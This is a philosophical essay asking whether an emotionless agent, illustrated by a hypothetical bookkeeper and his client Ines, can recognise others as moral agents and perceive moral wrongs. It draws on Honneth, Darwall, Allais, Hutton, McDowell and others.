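Axel Honneth, a German social philosopher, begins with people whom others ignore. The narrator of Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man* is a black man whom white people look straight through, though their eyesight is fine. *Stein and Honneth on Empathy and Emotional Recognition* (Jardine, 2015) explains that, for Honneth, a person is literally visible to someone who correctly identifies her as present, but socially visible only if others also show by their gestures that they affirm her as a person. Honneth's examples of such gestures include a sparkling smile for a friend at a party, a hint of gratitude towards a cleaner, and the same quick nod for a black passenger as for everyone else in the train compartment.

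Honneth calls such gestures "meta-actions", because they tell someone what actions to expect. A greeting lets Ines count on decent treatment, and the lack of one warns her that she may not get it. He also says each gesture signals an "emotional readiness to engage morally with the addressee". But readiness is a disposition, and people can signal it, sincerely or not, while feeling nothing in particular. Schaub's *Three Models of Aesthetic Recognition* quotes Shulamith Firestone, who dreamed of a "smile boycott" in which women would smile only when something pleased them. The boycott would be pointless if women's smiles already reflected their feelings. And if a gesture matters because of the treatment it signals, Ines is better off with a stiff nod from the bookkeeper, who will deal honestly with her for years, than with a lovely smile from the con artist.

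Jardine adds that recognising someone's legal rights might require no particular emotion or gesture. When gestures do matter, it is often because of who else receives them. A passenger who nods to everyone except the black man insults him, while one who nods to nobody is unfriendly but hasn't singled anyone out. If the bookkeeper is equally expressionless with everyone, he resembles the second passenger, and he could learn to nod.

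Honneth later defended a stronger claim, that knowing other people at all depends on an elementary recognition that includes sympathy. Hatred looks like an obvious counterexample, but he replies that people who respond to someone with hostility still have a residual sense of not having done her justice. Jardine objects that people often feel their hostility is entirely justified, and that only an unusually compassionate and self-critical person would feel this sense of injustice every time. He concludes that if some basic recognition underlies hatred and indifference as well as love, it must be more basic than any particular emotion.

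This only partly supports the case for the unemotional agent. Jardine shows that recognising someone doesn't require sympathising with her, but he is describing people who have emotions. He still thinks emotion typically accompanies recognition, and he doesn't argue that a being without any emotions could recognise anybody.

### Demands and the standing to make them

Stephen Darwall's account in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) is more directly about moral agency. He imagines that somebody is standing on your foot. You could appeal to his sympathy, so that he sees your pain as a bad thing he can stop. That reason would apply just as well to a bystander who could pull him off. Or you could tell him to get off, as someone with the authority to demand it. You would then be giving him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason, which depends on your authority to make the claim and on his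 being accountable to you. It makes sense to address such a reason only to someone who can see that the demand is legitimate and comply for that reason.

On this view, to regard people as moral agents is to see them as subject to a demand for goodwill and entitled to it in return. Darwall calls this recognition respect. Allais, in *Freedom and Forgiveness*, points out that it underlies both gratitude and resentment, so it can't be the same as either. She thinks these attitudes add an appraisal of how well the person has met the demand. Similarly, Bingle (2016), in *Agency and Resentment*, reads Strawson as holding that being prone to the reactive attitudes towards people presupposes that they are agents.

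This is awkward for Rietti's premise, which needs the dependence to run the other way. If resenting Ines presupposes regarding her as an agent, then nobody can resent her without regarding her as one. It doesn't follow that regarding her as an agent requires being able to resent her. Similarly, holding a driving licence presupposes passing a test, but a person can pass the test and never apply for the licence.

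Strong feelings are also not enough for recognition. *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, by Behdadi, distinguishes a "you-perspective" from an "it-perspective". If I ask what my friend needs to stay healthy, I am treating her as an object of care, however much I love her. If I ask what she would say if I did this, or how I could justify it to her, I am treating her as someone who can make claims on me. In an example Behdadi takes from Elizabeth Anderson, white abolitionists in America before the Civil War tended to present slaves as objects of pity, and failed to move the argument beyond cruelty and welfare. Black abolitionists demanded respect as people entitled to it. The white abolitionists' pity was presumably sincere, but it left out the kind of recognition Darwall describes.

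The you-perspective may not need emotion as well. Darwall says that people who are open to being addressed by someone become vulnerable to that person and so see themselves from that person's point of view, which sounds emotional. But Behdadi says that taking this perspective is simply caring what others would think or say about one's actions, even if they never find out. A standing concern, which may not involve any emotion, would fit that description.

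Beglin (2018), in *Taking Each Other Seriously*, goes further and argues that philosophers should explain responsible agency by the concern that leaves people prone to reactive attitudes, because the attitudes are too varied to support a theory. Someone who has this "basic concern" about another person gives her outlook a kind of authority, so that it can challenge or confirm his own view of what matters. Suppose Ines thinks the bookkeeper was wrong to tell her brother about her debts. If the bookkeeper has the basic concern about her, he has to consider whether she is right rather than just note that she is annoyed.

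Beglin tentatively lists three capacities that a responsible agent needs: acting on her own view of what is good, understanding what matters in a situation and reasoning accordingly, and conceiving of herself as one participant among others. Feeling isn't on the list. Beglin might still deny that the bookkeeper has the basic concern, since he introduces it as whatever makes people prone to resentment and gratitude, and a concern that never produced either might be a different one. But he would have to show this from the nature of the concern, and giving authority to another person's outlook doesn't obviously involve feeling anything.

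### The bookkeeper and the baker

The bookkeeper predicts that Ines will be late with her receipts in December, and she is. He tells her about a tax change that will cost her money. He asks her before moving her records to new software. He promises the accounts by Friday and finishes them on Thursday night. In March she shouts at him in front of her staff about a missing invoice, which later turns up in her nephew's car.

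He might be doing all this out of calculation. He asks about the software because clients complain if he doesn't, and he keeps promises because a good reputation brings in work. He treats Ines's shouting as a fact about how she behaves when the till is short. He would lie to her if it were safe and profitable. This calculating bookkeeper recognises that Ines has a mind, but otherwise he is like the con artist, only more patient.

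Or the bookkeeper might be conscientious. He asks about the software because the records and the decision are hers. He would keep his promise even if she had forgotten it, and would consider himself free of it if she released him. When the invoice turns up, he tells her that she shouldn't have spoken to him like that and that she owes him an apology. He means it, though he isn't hurt. The conscientious bookkeeper and the calculating one might be indistinguishable for a year. Neither has ever felt anything, so the difference between them can't be felt emotion.

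The conscientious version of the bookkeeper still lacks something, because he feels nothing in response to what Ines does. Her insults don't hurt him, her apology brings him no relief, and he takes no pleasure in being thanked. She might prefer a bookkeeper with a temper, who would at least be glad when they made up. But much of what she would miss is closeness, and most people aren't close to most of the people they regard as moral agents. Rietti's premise requires a more basic lack, one that keeps the bookkeeper from regarding Ines as a moral agent at all.

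One can argue that judgement is enough for an unemotional man to regard someone as a moral agent. He believes that Ines owes other people reasons for how she treats them and that they owe her reasons too, and he acts on this belief even when it is to his disadvantage. If that doesn't count as regarding her as a moral agent, "regarding" seems to mean "having feelings about", and the premise that it requires emotion is true only by definition.

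Allais provides the best basis for an answer. She thinks that reactive attitudes are affective ways of seeing a person, and that seeing the person as responsible is part of their content. Much as in the perceptual theory of emotion, the feeling of resentment itself presents the offender in a certain way, and isn't just added to a belief. Someone can criticise a clock for being unreliable without judging its worthiness or treating its slowness as ill will. Allais argues that the judgements a person can make without affect are fundamentally different from those that involve seeing people as responsible. Perhaps one can judge that a dog is dangerous without fearing it, but she doubts that one can judge with the same detachment how a wrong reflects on the person who did it.

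The clock comparison works well against the calculating bookkeeper, whose opinion of Ines's temper is much like an opinion about a clock, but less well against the conscientious one. Allais distinguishes people from clocks by appealing to reasons and causes. From the participant stance, we see Ines's shouting as something she chose to do for what she took to be a reason. If we saw it as the effect of her strongest desire, it would differ from the ticking of a clock only in complexity. The conscientious bookkeeper does see her as having chosen, since he tells her that she had no good reason to shout, a criticism that would make no sense if applied to a clock. To exclude him, Allais would need to show that only someone with feelings can see another person's conduct in this way, but she says only that it isn't clear how, without affect, we could appraise agents.

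Forgiveness, her main subject, is harder for him. She holds that people who have been wronged are entitled to resentment but not obliged to feel it, so they can give it up while still believing that the offender did wrong and had no excuse. But it is irrational to give up a belief that the evidence still supports. If the bookkeeper has only judgements, he can waive the apology, as he might waive a late fee, but he can't rationally think better of Ines than the evidence supports.

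That would be a real loss, and Ines might notice it. But it isn't a failure to regard her as an agent. A man who can't stop holding a wrong against someone is still treating her as responsible for it. Allais describes a person who announces that she has stopped feeling angry but will never think of the offender in the same way again. As Allais says, the offender won't feel forgiven. The anger has gone and the blame hasn't, which is roughly the bookkeeper's position. (Allais could reply that the remaining blame is still affective, only cooler. That may be true of human beings, but she would then need to say what the coolness consists of, if not a judgement that continues to affect how one treats the person.)

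Judgement alone isn't enough for recognition. Someone could sincerely believe that Ines is owed reasons without that belief ever influencing what he does, as Cavell's slave owner knows that his slaves are human. But the conscientious bookkeeper's judgement does influence what he does, because he has concern, and adding a painful or pleasant feeling wouldn't obviously give Ines a standing that she lacks without it.

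### Detachment and its reasons

*The objective stance and the boundary problem* (Bagnoli, 2021) is mainly about why people take the objective stance. Sometimes their reasons are about the other person. It would be unfair to blame a deluded man for something he couldn't control, and cruel if he felt the force of the blame without understanding it. People also take the stance for reasons about themselves. The victim of an abusive partner may come to see him as driven by uncontrollable rage because treating him as someone who acts for reasons has become too painful. A person may also keep her distance from a self-obsessed acquaintance before any trouble starts, or turn cold towards someone in revenge.

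Bagnoli thinks that taking the objective stance towards someone always disempowers her in a basic sense, even when there are good reasons for it. One party decides alone, and the other loses some of her standing to be called to account and to answer back. She keeps some claim to respect, and people can still wrong her while taking the stance, for example by taking it without good reason.

The bookkeeper's lack of resentment doesn't fit neatly into either category. The explanation lies in him, not in Ines, but he has no reason for it, since he never chose it and it may not serve any interest of his. Bagnoli's distinction still helps to show what his detachment means. Someone who doesn't resent Ines because he thinks she is incapable of behaving better is denying that she is fully a moral agent, but someone who is worn out, or who has no resentment to feel, isn't denying anything about her.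 Coldness can even depend on blame when it is a form of revenge. A woman who stops speaking to her brother because of something he said at their father's funeral may show him neither warmth nor anger for ten years while still holding him responsible.

Bagnoli also argues that shielding people from reactive attitudes can harm them. Children learn what they have done to others partly from others' anger and hurt, often before they understand why it was wrong, and adults still learn this way. If everyone Ines dealt with were like the bookkeeper, she would have less to learn from. But he tells her when she has wronged him and listens to her defence, so she keeps the chance to answer back, which the objective stance would take from her.

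### Would the unemotional agent be alone?

Rietti's charge of solipsism faced the difficulty that an agent without reactive attitudes has none towards itself either, and so should see no moral agents anywhere. A defender could try to answer this by appealing to deliberation. When the bookkeeper is deciding whether to tell Ines about the tax change, he can't just predict what he will do. He has to ask what he has reason to do, and in doing so he treats himself as someone who acts for reasons, whether or not he can feel guilt. He doesn't have to treat Ines this way, because he can simply predict what she will do. In the terms of Allais's contrast, he would see his own reasons as considerations worth acting on and hers as causes of her behaviour. Human beings supposedly escape this predicament because resentment and gratitude present other people's actions as expressions of their wills, but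 the bookkeeper lacks those attitudes and so would recognise no agent except himself.

This gives "solipsism" a clear sense, but it isn't clear what would keep the bookkeeper in that position. Suppose Ines explains that she wants her records on paper because the new software locks her out whenever the bakery's connection fails, and he changes his mind because she has a point. He has then treated her point as a reason, with the same weight as one he had thought of himself. He can do that without resenting her or being grateful to her. The calculating bookkeeper, who only manages his clients, may be a solipsist of this kind, but he lacks concern as well as feeling.

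The idea of a sole moral agent also seems coherent. The last adult on an island with a dozen toddlers would be the only moral agent there, and she wouldn't contradict herself by thinking so. If the bookkeeper counted himself as a moral agent on grounds that he could see applied to Ines too, but denied that she was one, he would be inconsistent. This would be an ordinary inconsistency that he could correct by thinking harder.

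A better argument for incoherence comes from the tradition Honneth works in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a story of Hegel's in which one person attacks another's property, mainly to remind him that she too is a person with moral standing, a fact he ignored when he took possession of it. The fight that follows can't get her what she wants, because it ends with one of them dead or enslaved. A common lesson from Hegel is that recognition is worth having only from someone you recognise in turn. If moral agency is a status people have only by recognising one another, then someone who recognised nobody couldn't have it, and would be wrong to think he did.

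Even if that is right, it supports only Rietti's first premise, that a moral agent must be able to regard others as moral agents. It doesn't show what regarding them in that way consists of. The bookkeeper can recognise other moral agents if judgement and concern are enough, but not if recognition requires feeling. The charge of solipsism can't settle which view is right, because it applies only if premise 2 is already true.

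A follower of Wittgenstein might object that the bookkeeper couldn't even have the concept of a moral agent. Säätelä holds that our concept of a person depends on a web of human relationships within which the attitude towards a soul makes sense. But not everyone who uses the concept needs to have the usual reactions, just as a tone-deaf person can learn from musicians what it is to sing flat. The objection would be stronger against a whole society of unemotional agents, who would have nobody to learn from.

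### Claims without full responsibility

The bookkeeper seems to be responsible without having reactive attitudes. Behdadi (2024), in *Blame as participant anger*, argues that young children and dogs can have reactive attitudes without being responsible, at least in the way adults are. Behdadi distinguishes two positions in the practice of blame, the claimant who blames and the defendant who is blamed. Philosophers usually ask only who can be a defendant.

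Behdadi thinks that the child and the dog in the following two cases may both be blaming someone. Nour, who is three, cries angrily at her father, pouting and frowning, because he promised that she could lick the frosting off the beaters when he finished mixing a cake, but then rinsed them in the sink out of habit. Molly, a dog, is resting on a couch when a visitor reaches for her head. She ducks and licks her snout, then pins back her ears and tries to deflect his hand, then growls. When he still doesn't stop, she snarls and snaps at the air.

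Behdadi answers the objection that Nour and Molly are merely frustrated, as an adult might be with broken headphones, by considering what makes the anger stop. Frustration ends when the obstacle is gone. Someone who blames another wants a response, so the blame should fade when the other party shows that he has understood, for example by apologising, and persist if he laughs or sends Nour to her room. Nour doesn't expect an answer from a stone she has stubbed her toe on. Molly kills mosquitoes without warning, but she gave the visitor several warnings. Behdadi also cites studies in which young children took intentions into account and responded well to apologies, and in which dogs reacted differently to accidental and deliberate acts.

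This test works better for Nour than for Molly. If the visitor backs away, he shows Molly that he has understood, but he also removes the hand, so frustration explains her calming down as well as blame does. Even her warnings could be an easy way to drive off a large animal that she would rather not fight. Nour can't get the frosting back, so if her father's apology calms her and a distraction doesn't, frustration is a poor explanation, although his attention alone may comfort her.

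Suppose Behdadi is right at least about Nour. She can resent her father for breaking a promise, and he should probably apologise to her, but it would still be wrong to blame her as one would blame an adult. Behdadi compares leaving a toddler and an adult alone for half an hour with a pan of freshly baked cookies. The toddler finds it much harder not to take one, so if she does, it is generally weak evidence about her goodwill. She may also be unable to understand why someone is angry with her. Behdadi would count her as a claimant in the community of moral agents, but uses "moral agent" to cover more than beings who can be responsible for what they do. Whatever one calls her, she has reactive attitudes and isn't fully responsible, so having those attitudes can't be what makes someone fully responsible.

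This doesn't refute Rietti, whose argument requires only that reactive attitudes be necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. But it weakens the idea that the two must go together because they are aspects of a single ability. Michael McKenna compares a moral agent to a competent speaker of a language, who can talk and understand, and holds that the skills of being responsible and of holding others responsible are similarly connected. Behdadi grants that the same basic features underlie both positions within one individual, but argues that two parties can owe each other different things, because blame has to be intelligible to its target and fair.

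The conscientious bookkeeper would be Nour's opposite, someone who can fairly be held to account but never makes a claim in anger. Behdadi doesn't discuss such a case, and the concession about shared features could count against it if those features include emotions. But the reasons for treating Nour leniently don't apply to the bookkeeper, because he understands what Ines is complaining about when she blames him and could resist the cookies all afternoon.

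## Seeing what matters morally without emotion

Even if the conscientious bookkeeper recognises Ines as a moral agent, he might not notice when someone wrongs her. Suppose he goes with her to the bank to explain her accounts, and her brother comes along because he has the car. When Ines asks about the repayment terms, the loan officer gives the answer to her brother. He does this with every question she asks for forty minutes, always politely, and then approves the loan at a good rate. A friend of Ines's who was there would probably be indignant within five minutes, but the bookkeeper might leave thinking the meeting had gone well.

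The friend's indignation seems to draw her attention to where the officer is looking, when she might have been thinking about the interest rate. It also seems to make what he is doing look insulting to her, where a camera would record only a man turning his head, and to give her some reason to believe that he has wronged Ines. Philosophers call this moral perception, which means becoming aware of morally important features of a situation without inferring them from principles. If every moral agent needs moral perception, and moral perception requires emotion, then the global claim follows whether or not regarding people as agents requires resentment.

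### Murdoch, McDowell, Little and Goldie

Iris Murdoch's best-known example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. The mother finds her daughter-in-law common, noisy and childish, but always treats her beautifully. Then she realises that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and decides to look again. Over time she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch calls this way of looking "attention", which she describes as "a just and loving gaze" at an individual.

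Although the word "loving" suggests that emotion is necessary, the emotion in the story, jealousy, gets in the way, and the mother-in-law gets past it by deciding to look again. Murdoch also described love, in an earlier essay, as the very difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real, and perhaps a person could realise that without any particular feeling. Such a person might need imagination more than emotion. Ratajczyk (2023), in *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension*, objects to the usual idea of moral perception as registering properties such as wrongness, and says it involves apprehending reality imaginatively. That fits the mother-in-law quite well, since she has no new facts about the girl.

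John McDowell compares values to colours. On the view of colour he has in mind, red is a real feature of tomatoes, but it makes sense only in relation to creatures who see as humans do. People agree much more about what is red than about what is cruel. Vance and Werner (2022), in *Attentional Moral Perception*, explain that McDowell accounts for this difference by treating seeing values as an expertise, like a bird-watcher's, that some people have and others lack. McDowell says that people come to spot values through the "training of feelings", and Hutton (2023), in *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can*, suspects that philosophers like him used perception as a metaphor for emotion.

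McDowell also thinks that no list of non-moral features could replace this expertise. Lending someone money can be kind, humiliating, or a way of gaining power over them, and only someone who understands the point of calling things kind can tell which loans are kind. So a rulebook wouldn't be enough for the bookkeeper. But in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), McDowell accepts that an outsider could apply a community's concept of a virtue without sharing its admiration for that virtue. He doubts only that the outsider could do so without at least trying to make sense of the admiration, which the bookkeeper can try to do.

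Margaret Olivia Little gives emotion two roles in *Seeing and Caring* (1995). Caring about people helps someone to notice reliably the details that matter to them, but Little regards this role as contingent, and caring has substitutes. A good customs officer, for example, notices when people are nervous without caring about them. But Little thinks emotions and motives are necessary for an independent understanding of moral concepts. On this view, someone who had never recoiled from cruelty could learn what other people call cruel, but her use of the word would always depend on theirs.

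In *Emotions, Feelings and Intentionality* (2002), Peter Goldie describes Irene, a scientist who knows everything about how ice injures people but has never been afraid of it. When she slips and feels fear, she comes to think of the danger in a new way. The feeling adds to her understanding, but she could already identify thin ice and warn skaters off it, presumably better than most people. Little makes a larger claim than Goldie's example supports, because a person whose moral concepts are all borrowed may not be acting for moral reasons of her own.

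### Attention by itself

Vance and Werner propose a version of moral perception that assumes less than others do, which they call attentional moral perception. It requires a person to see the ordinary features that make an act cruel, such as a wince, and to attend to them readily enough to influence what she then judges and does. On a more ambitious version, she can literally see that the act is cruel, as she can see that it is sudden. In an example they take from Lawrence Blum, John and Joan are sitting on a subway train near a woman standing with two full shopping bags. John has seen the woman, but only Joan is aware that she is uncomfortable. Vance and Werner think differences in attention explain why some people notice what others overlook and are less often mistaken about who is suffering. They also think attention explains how people recognise that a situation raises a moral issue before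 they apply any theory to it.

Vance and Werner cite experiments to support this. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is close to the limit of what people can consciously see. Participants identified moral words, such as "victim" and "justice", faster and more often than other words of the same length and frequency. The moral words were also more emotionally charged, but this didn't fully explain the difference. In a study by Teoh and colleagues, people accepted or rejected ways of dividing money with a stranger. When they had only a second and a half, their generosity depended heavily on whether they looked first at their own payoff or the stranger's. Their generosity also shifted when the experimenters controlled which payoff they saw first. When they had ten seconds, where they looked first made no difference.

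The money experiment is the better evidence, because the experimenters controlled what people attended to, and because reading the word "victim" isn't much like noticing a victim. Toribio Mateas (2024) argues in *Seeing Wrongness* that the best explanation of such findings is mainly cognitive, not perceptual. That is a serious problem for a theory of perception, but it matters less for the unemotional agent, who has to notice what is morally important but doesn't have to do so through perception.

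The definition of attentional moral perception doesn't include emotion. The participants presumably had emotions, so the experiments can't show how attention would work without emotion. But there is no obvious reason somebody couldn't train the bookkeeper to watch who answers whom, as a driving instructor trains a learner to check for cyclists.

### Tolstoy at the guillotine

After this training, the bookkeeper would notice that Ines had asked eleven questions and that the officer had looked at her brother while answering each one. As Hutton points out, this isn't yet moral knowledge. Facts about who looked at whom don't imply an insult without a moral premise, and attention to the facts can't provide that premise. Some of the relevant facts can't be perceived either. To understand that a remark is a racist dog whistle, a listener needs to know some history. Emotions can reflect that history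 because they respond to memory and background knowledge as well as to what a person perceives.

The bookkeeper does have a moral premise, because he believes that Ines has a right to answers about her own loan. With this belief and some attention, he can work out that the officer wronged her. Hutton doesn't deny that people can reason like this, but he is more interested in experiences that overturn a person's moral premises.

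His main example comes from Tolstoy's *A Confession*. As a young man, Tolstoy believed in an ethics of progress, and so thought capital punishment was sometimes justified because it helped society develop. Then he watched an execution in Paris. When he saw heads part from bodies and heard them thump into the box, he understood "not just with my intellect but with my whole being" that no theory of progress could justify what he was seeing.

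Hutton argues that attention can't explain this change. Tolstoy already knew that guillotines cut off heads, and a friend reminding him of it in a discussion about progress would have given him no reason to change his mind. He wasn't applying his old principles to a new case either, because he gave those principles up. Something with moral content must have conflicted with them. Hutton thinks it was Tolstoy's horror and repugnance, which presented the execution as wrong, and that Tolstoy then abandoned the theory to make his beliefs consistent again.

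But horror alone can't have shown Tolstoy that the execution was wrong. Someone seeing an amputation for the first time may be just as horrified, but nobody expects him to conclude that amputation is wrong, because he knows what it is for. Tolstoy also thought he knew what the execution was for, so his horror alone doesn't explain why he was right to trust it over his theory.

In *Moral Experience*, Hutton tries to isolate what emotion contributes by varying another example. Fred is a utilitarian who has thought hard about slavery and accepts that it would be justified if it did enough good. He watches *Roots*, the 1977 television series about an enslaved family, and gives up utilitarianism. Barney starts with the same beliefs and understands what the characters think and feel, but has no emotional response to them. Hutton sees no reason to think that Barney would change his mind. Wilma,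 who has ordinary emotions, reads the novel instead of watching the series, and is as likely as Fred to change her mind. So the change of outlook seems to vary with the person's emotional response, whether or not they see the events on screen.

These comparisons don't isolate emotion as well as they seem to, because we naturally imagine that Barney also doesn't care what happens to the characters, and his lack of concern might explain why he doesn't change his mind. If he does treat each of their lives as mattering, he may realise, when a daughter is sold away from her parents, that he had underestimated the suffering his theory would allow. Hutton would answer that Fred already knew how much suffering slavery causes. But someone can know all the relevant facts and still misjudge how much they matter together, and a long, detailed story gives anyone who cares a reason to reassess them. Humans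 probably make this assessment largely by feeling, but that may not be true of every possible agent.

Another of Hutton's pairs has a similar difficulty. Pius condemns sex outside marriage, gets to know and admire a couple next door, and can't bring himself to condemn them when he learns that they aren't married. Benedict starts with the same views and has the same sort of neighbours, but he forms no bond with them and keeps his views. But Benedict also knows less about his neighbours. If he had seen them nurse each other through the winter, he would have had evidence that his rule condemns something good, even if he felt no affection for them.

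Hutton also suggests that attentional moral perception is an effect of emotion, which captures attention and holds it on its object while the person takes in more. For example, someone who is starting to get angry at a remark notices the speaker's wry smile, realises that he is teasing, and calms down. Yet Hutton grants in a note that the start of an emotion presumably depends on some monitoring of the surroundings before attention is engaged. This monitoring can therefore pick out potentially important things before any emotion occurs. In humans it may work by setting off emotions, but it could in principle alert an unemotional agent directly.

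### Relying on unreliable emotions

Emotions often misrepresent situations. Someone who grew up in a homophobic society may be indignant when two men kiss in the street, and someone with a hangover may be indignant at a harmless remark. If people believed everything their emotions told them, they would have many false moral beliefs, and a habit that produces many false beliefs isn't a source of knowledge. In *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, Hutton (2025) accepts that emotions are unreliable but argues that a habit of relying on them can still be reliable if people notice signs that an emotion has gone wrong, which philosophers call defeaters, and then suspend judgement.

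He explains the idea with an example about eyesight. Suppose that 99 per cent of what a person seems to see by day is accurate, but only half of what she seems to see at night, and that she has as many visual experiences by day as at night. If she always believes what she seems to see, about 75 per cent of the resulting beliefs will be true. If she believes it only by day, 99 per cent will be true, although her eyesight has not improved.

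The defeaters for emotion include embarrassment at one's own indignation, a feeling of doubt, a bad mood that nothing seems to justify, a conflict with other beliefs, and other people's reactions. Hutton imagines a woman, Amina, who has 1,000 moral emotions, of which 800 fit their objects and 200 don't. She is embarrassed or otherwise uneasy about 200 of them, including 160 of the ones that don't fit. If she ignores all 200, she keeps 760 accurate emotions and 40 inaccurate ones, so 95 per cent of her beliefs are true. If she also heeds her feelings of doubt, which are about as good a guide and mostly overlap with her unease, the figure rises to 98.9 per cent.

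The result depends on how well her unease picks out the inaccurate emotions. If only 100 of the 200 emotions she is uneasy about were inaccurate, she would get to 87.5 per cent. Prejudice is likely to produce this sort of failure. A man who learned as a boy to be disgusted by gay couples probably didn't learn to be embarrassed by the disgust, and if his friends grew up in the same town, their reactions won't correct his. Hutton concedes that people whose emotions are badly misaligned, or whose errors come with too few warning signs, can't get moral knowledge in this way. His figures are only illustrative, but they show that fallible emotions can in principle support knowledge.

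If other people's reactions can improve Amina's judgement, they can also inform the bookkeeper's. He can treat the friend's indignation at the bank as evidence, and give it less weight if she is hungover or has long disliked the loan officer. He may not always have to depend on her, either. Hutton argues that emotions can track right and wrong because a well-brought-up person's emotions respond to the features that make acts right or wrong. Any other disposition that responded to the same features would track right and wrong equally well, and this explanation doesn't require it to involve feeling.

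### Grasping "red" and grasping "wrong"

Even if the bookkeeper's verdicts are accurate, he might not fully understand them. Raffaele Rodogno argues along these lines, as Semler (2025) discusses in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Rodogno thinks that a person can use the concept *morally wrong* correctly only if she understands when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it to the concept *red*, which on his view depends partly on the experience of seeing red. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of whatever she touches could tell that a tomato is the same colour as a fire engine. But she couldn't grasp why one colour is calming and another cheerful, because these connections depend on how colours look. Someone without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

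Semler replies that this sets the standard too high, since someone can be unable to make a few inferences about red and still have the concept. She compares the blind woman to Frank Jackson's Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees something red, but they seem to assume that she already had the concept of red. Semler also thinks the blind woman could make the missing inferences in another way. She could learn that blue calms people and what happens in their brains when it does, and she might guess that red suggests anger because it is associated with fire and blood. Third, Semler argues that we shouldn't assume a being without moral emotions would misuse the word "wrong", since a philosophical zombie would use it exactly as humans do.

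The zombie shows less than the other replies do, because it has every functional emotion a human has and so doesn't tell us whether an agent without them could use the word properly. The comparison with Mary is more helpful, but Mary can rely on sighted people to settle hard cases. The blind woman relies on them too, since somebody who could see had to decide which frequencies count as red. Nobody has a device for detecting wrongness, and if McDowell is right, nobody could build one that worked from non-moral features alone. So these replies don't answer Little's worry that an unemotional agent would only be borrowing other people's concept.

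But people can give reasons for thinking that something is wrong, and this helps the bookkeeper. If someone asks what was wrong with the officer's behaviour, the bookkeeper can answer that it was Ines's loan, that she had asked the questions, and that the officer treated her as if she couldn't follow the answers. Nobody can explain in this way why a tomato counts as red, so the blind woman has little to say if sighted people disagree with her about one. The bookkeeper can argue with the friend about the meeting and might turn out to be right. He can also judge which emotions are appropriate without having them, just as anyone can think a stranger's grief is warranted without sharing it.

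### An insult that does no other harm

The officer did Ines no harm apart from the disregard itself. She got her loan on good terms, and he was never openly rude. Resentment and indignation seem especially good at revealing wrongs like this because, as with Nora's trodden hand, they don't depend on how much damage was done. An agent who looked only for damage would find nothing wrong with the meeting.

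The bookkeeper can also look beyond damage and ask what the officer's behaviour shows about his attitude to Ines. There might be an innocent explanation. For example, the officer might be deaf in one ear, and her brother might have been sitting on his good side. If the bookkeeper rules out such explanations and remembers that the same officer spoke directly to a male client last month, he can conclude that the officer didn't think Ines worth addressing. He might realise this only in the car park, long after the friend did, but he is less likely than the friend to blame an officer who had an innocent reason.

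The bookkeeper would be worse at noticing wrongs against himself. Because insults don't hurt him, he would have to look for them, and he has little reason to. A client could treat him with contempt for years before he put the evidence together. This is a real gap in his knowledge, but it mostly concerns wrongs against himself, and someone who overlooks those can still see and care about what happens to others.

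He may be able to know how bad contempt is even if it has never hurt him. If contempt is bad because it hurts, he can find out from the people it hurts. Ines can tell him that she would rather have paid another half per cent and had the man look at her. If contempt is bad even when the victim never finds out, as when the officer makes fun of her after she has gone, then the hurt isn't what makes it bad, and it isn't clear why someone would need to have felt the hurt to know how bad it is.

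He would still need a way to recognise contempt in all its forms. A rule such as "answer the person who asked" would catch this officer, but not one who answered Ines directly in the voice people use for toddlers. Testimony is more flexible, since Ines can tell the bookkeeper what happened. Semler argues that it matters only whether an agent gets morally relevant information, not how, though she allows that an agent without feelings may have to rely more on sources other than emotion. But testimony requires that somebody else has noticed the wrong and is willing to talk about it.

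Learned patterns could help him see more of what matters morally. Hutton describes a teacher, Mr Jaded, who always knows when a pupil is being rude but can't say what makes the behaviour rude and no longer feels anything about it. Hutton suggests that Mr Jaded may have emotions he doesn't notice. In some experiments, people saw emotionally charged images for about 25 milliseconds, often reported no feelings, and still valued a drink differently afterwards. If Mr Jaded is like them, functional emotion may be guiding his judgments, although some philosophers would say that he has a feeling and overlooks it. Hutton also suggests that Mr Jaded may instead reason from principles he can't put into words, or from similarities to earlier cases. In that case he needs no emotion now, but he probably learned from those earlier cases when insolence still made him angry.

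The bookkeeper has no such years behind him. He could sit at the back of the classroom, guess which pupils were being rude, and check his guesses with the teachers. There is no obvious reason he shouldn't become good at it. A new form of rudeness would be harder to recognize. Suppose some pupils start applauding whenever a teacher with a stammer reaches the end of a sentence. Applause has always been a compliment before, so comparing this case with earlier applause would mislead him, and to find a better comparison he has to know which similarities matter. Many people would wince and know at once that the pupils were being rude, but the bookkeeper has to ask why they are clapping and whether they would clap for anyone else.

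### A wrong that nobody has named

Rules and testimony are least useful when nobody yet recognises a kind of behaviour as wrong. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), retells the story of Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until a professor's groping and unwanted kisses drove her to leave. When she applied for unemployment benefit in the 1970s, she couldn't explain why she had left and said her reasons were personal, and the authorities turned her down. Later she met a group of women who discovered that they had all had similar experiences, and they named the behaviour "sexual harassment".

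Emotion helped here, because the women could tell from their distress that something was wrong before they could say what it was. Feminist groups of the period relied on this deliberately. Hutton quotes a 1968 speech in which Kathie Sarachild urged women to pool their feelings and predicted that "our feelings will lead us to ideas and then to actions." An unemotional Wood would have lacked this prompt, but she would still have known that the professor kept interfering with her work, that she was using the stairs to avoid meeting him in the lift, and that he didn't treat men this way. Anyone who thought she and the men mattered equally could see from these facts that he was wronging her. But she might have regarded him as just another nuisance and never put the facts together.

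Emotion can also hide a wrong. In about 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay on the laws that punished men for having sex with each other. He looked for harm that would justify the punishments, found none, and concluded that the laws rested largely on antipathy. Most of his contemporaries felt that antipathy and so saw nothing wrong with the laws. Bentham had feelings, so his example doesn't prove that a being without any could have reached the same conclusion. But making his argument requires only concern for the men and a willingness to ask whether they had harmed anyone, and the bookkeeper has both.

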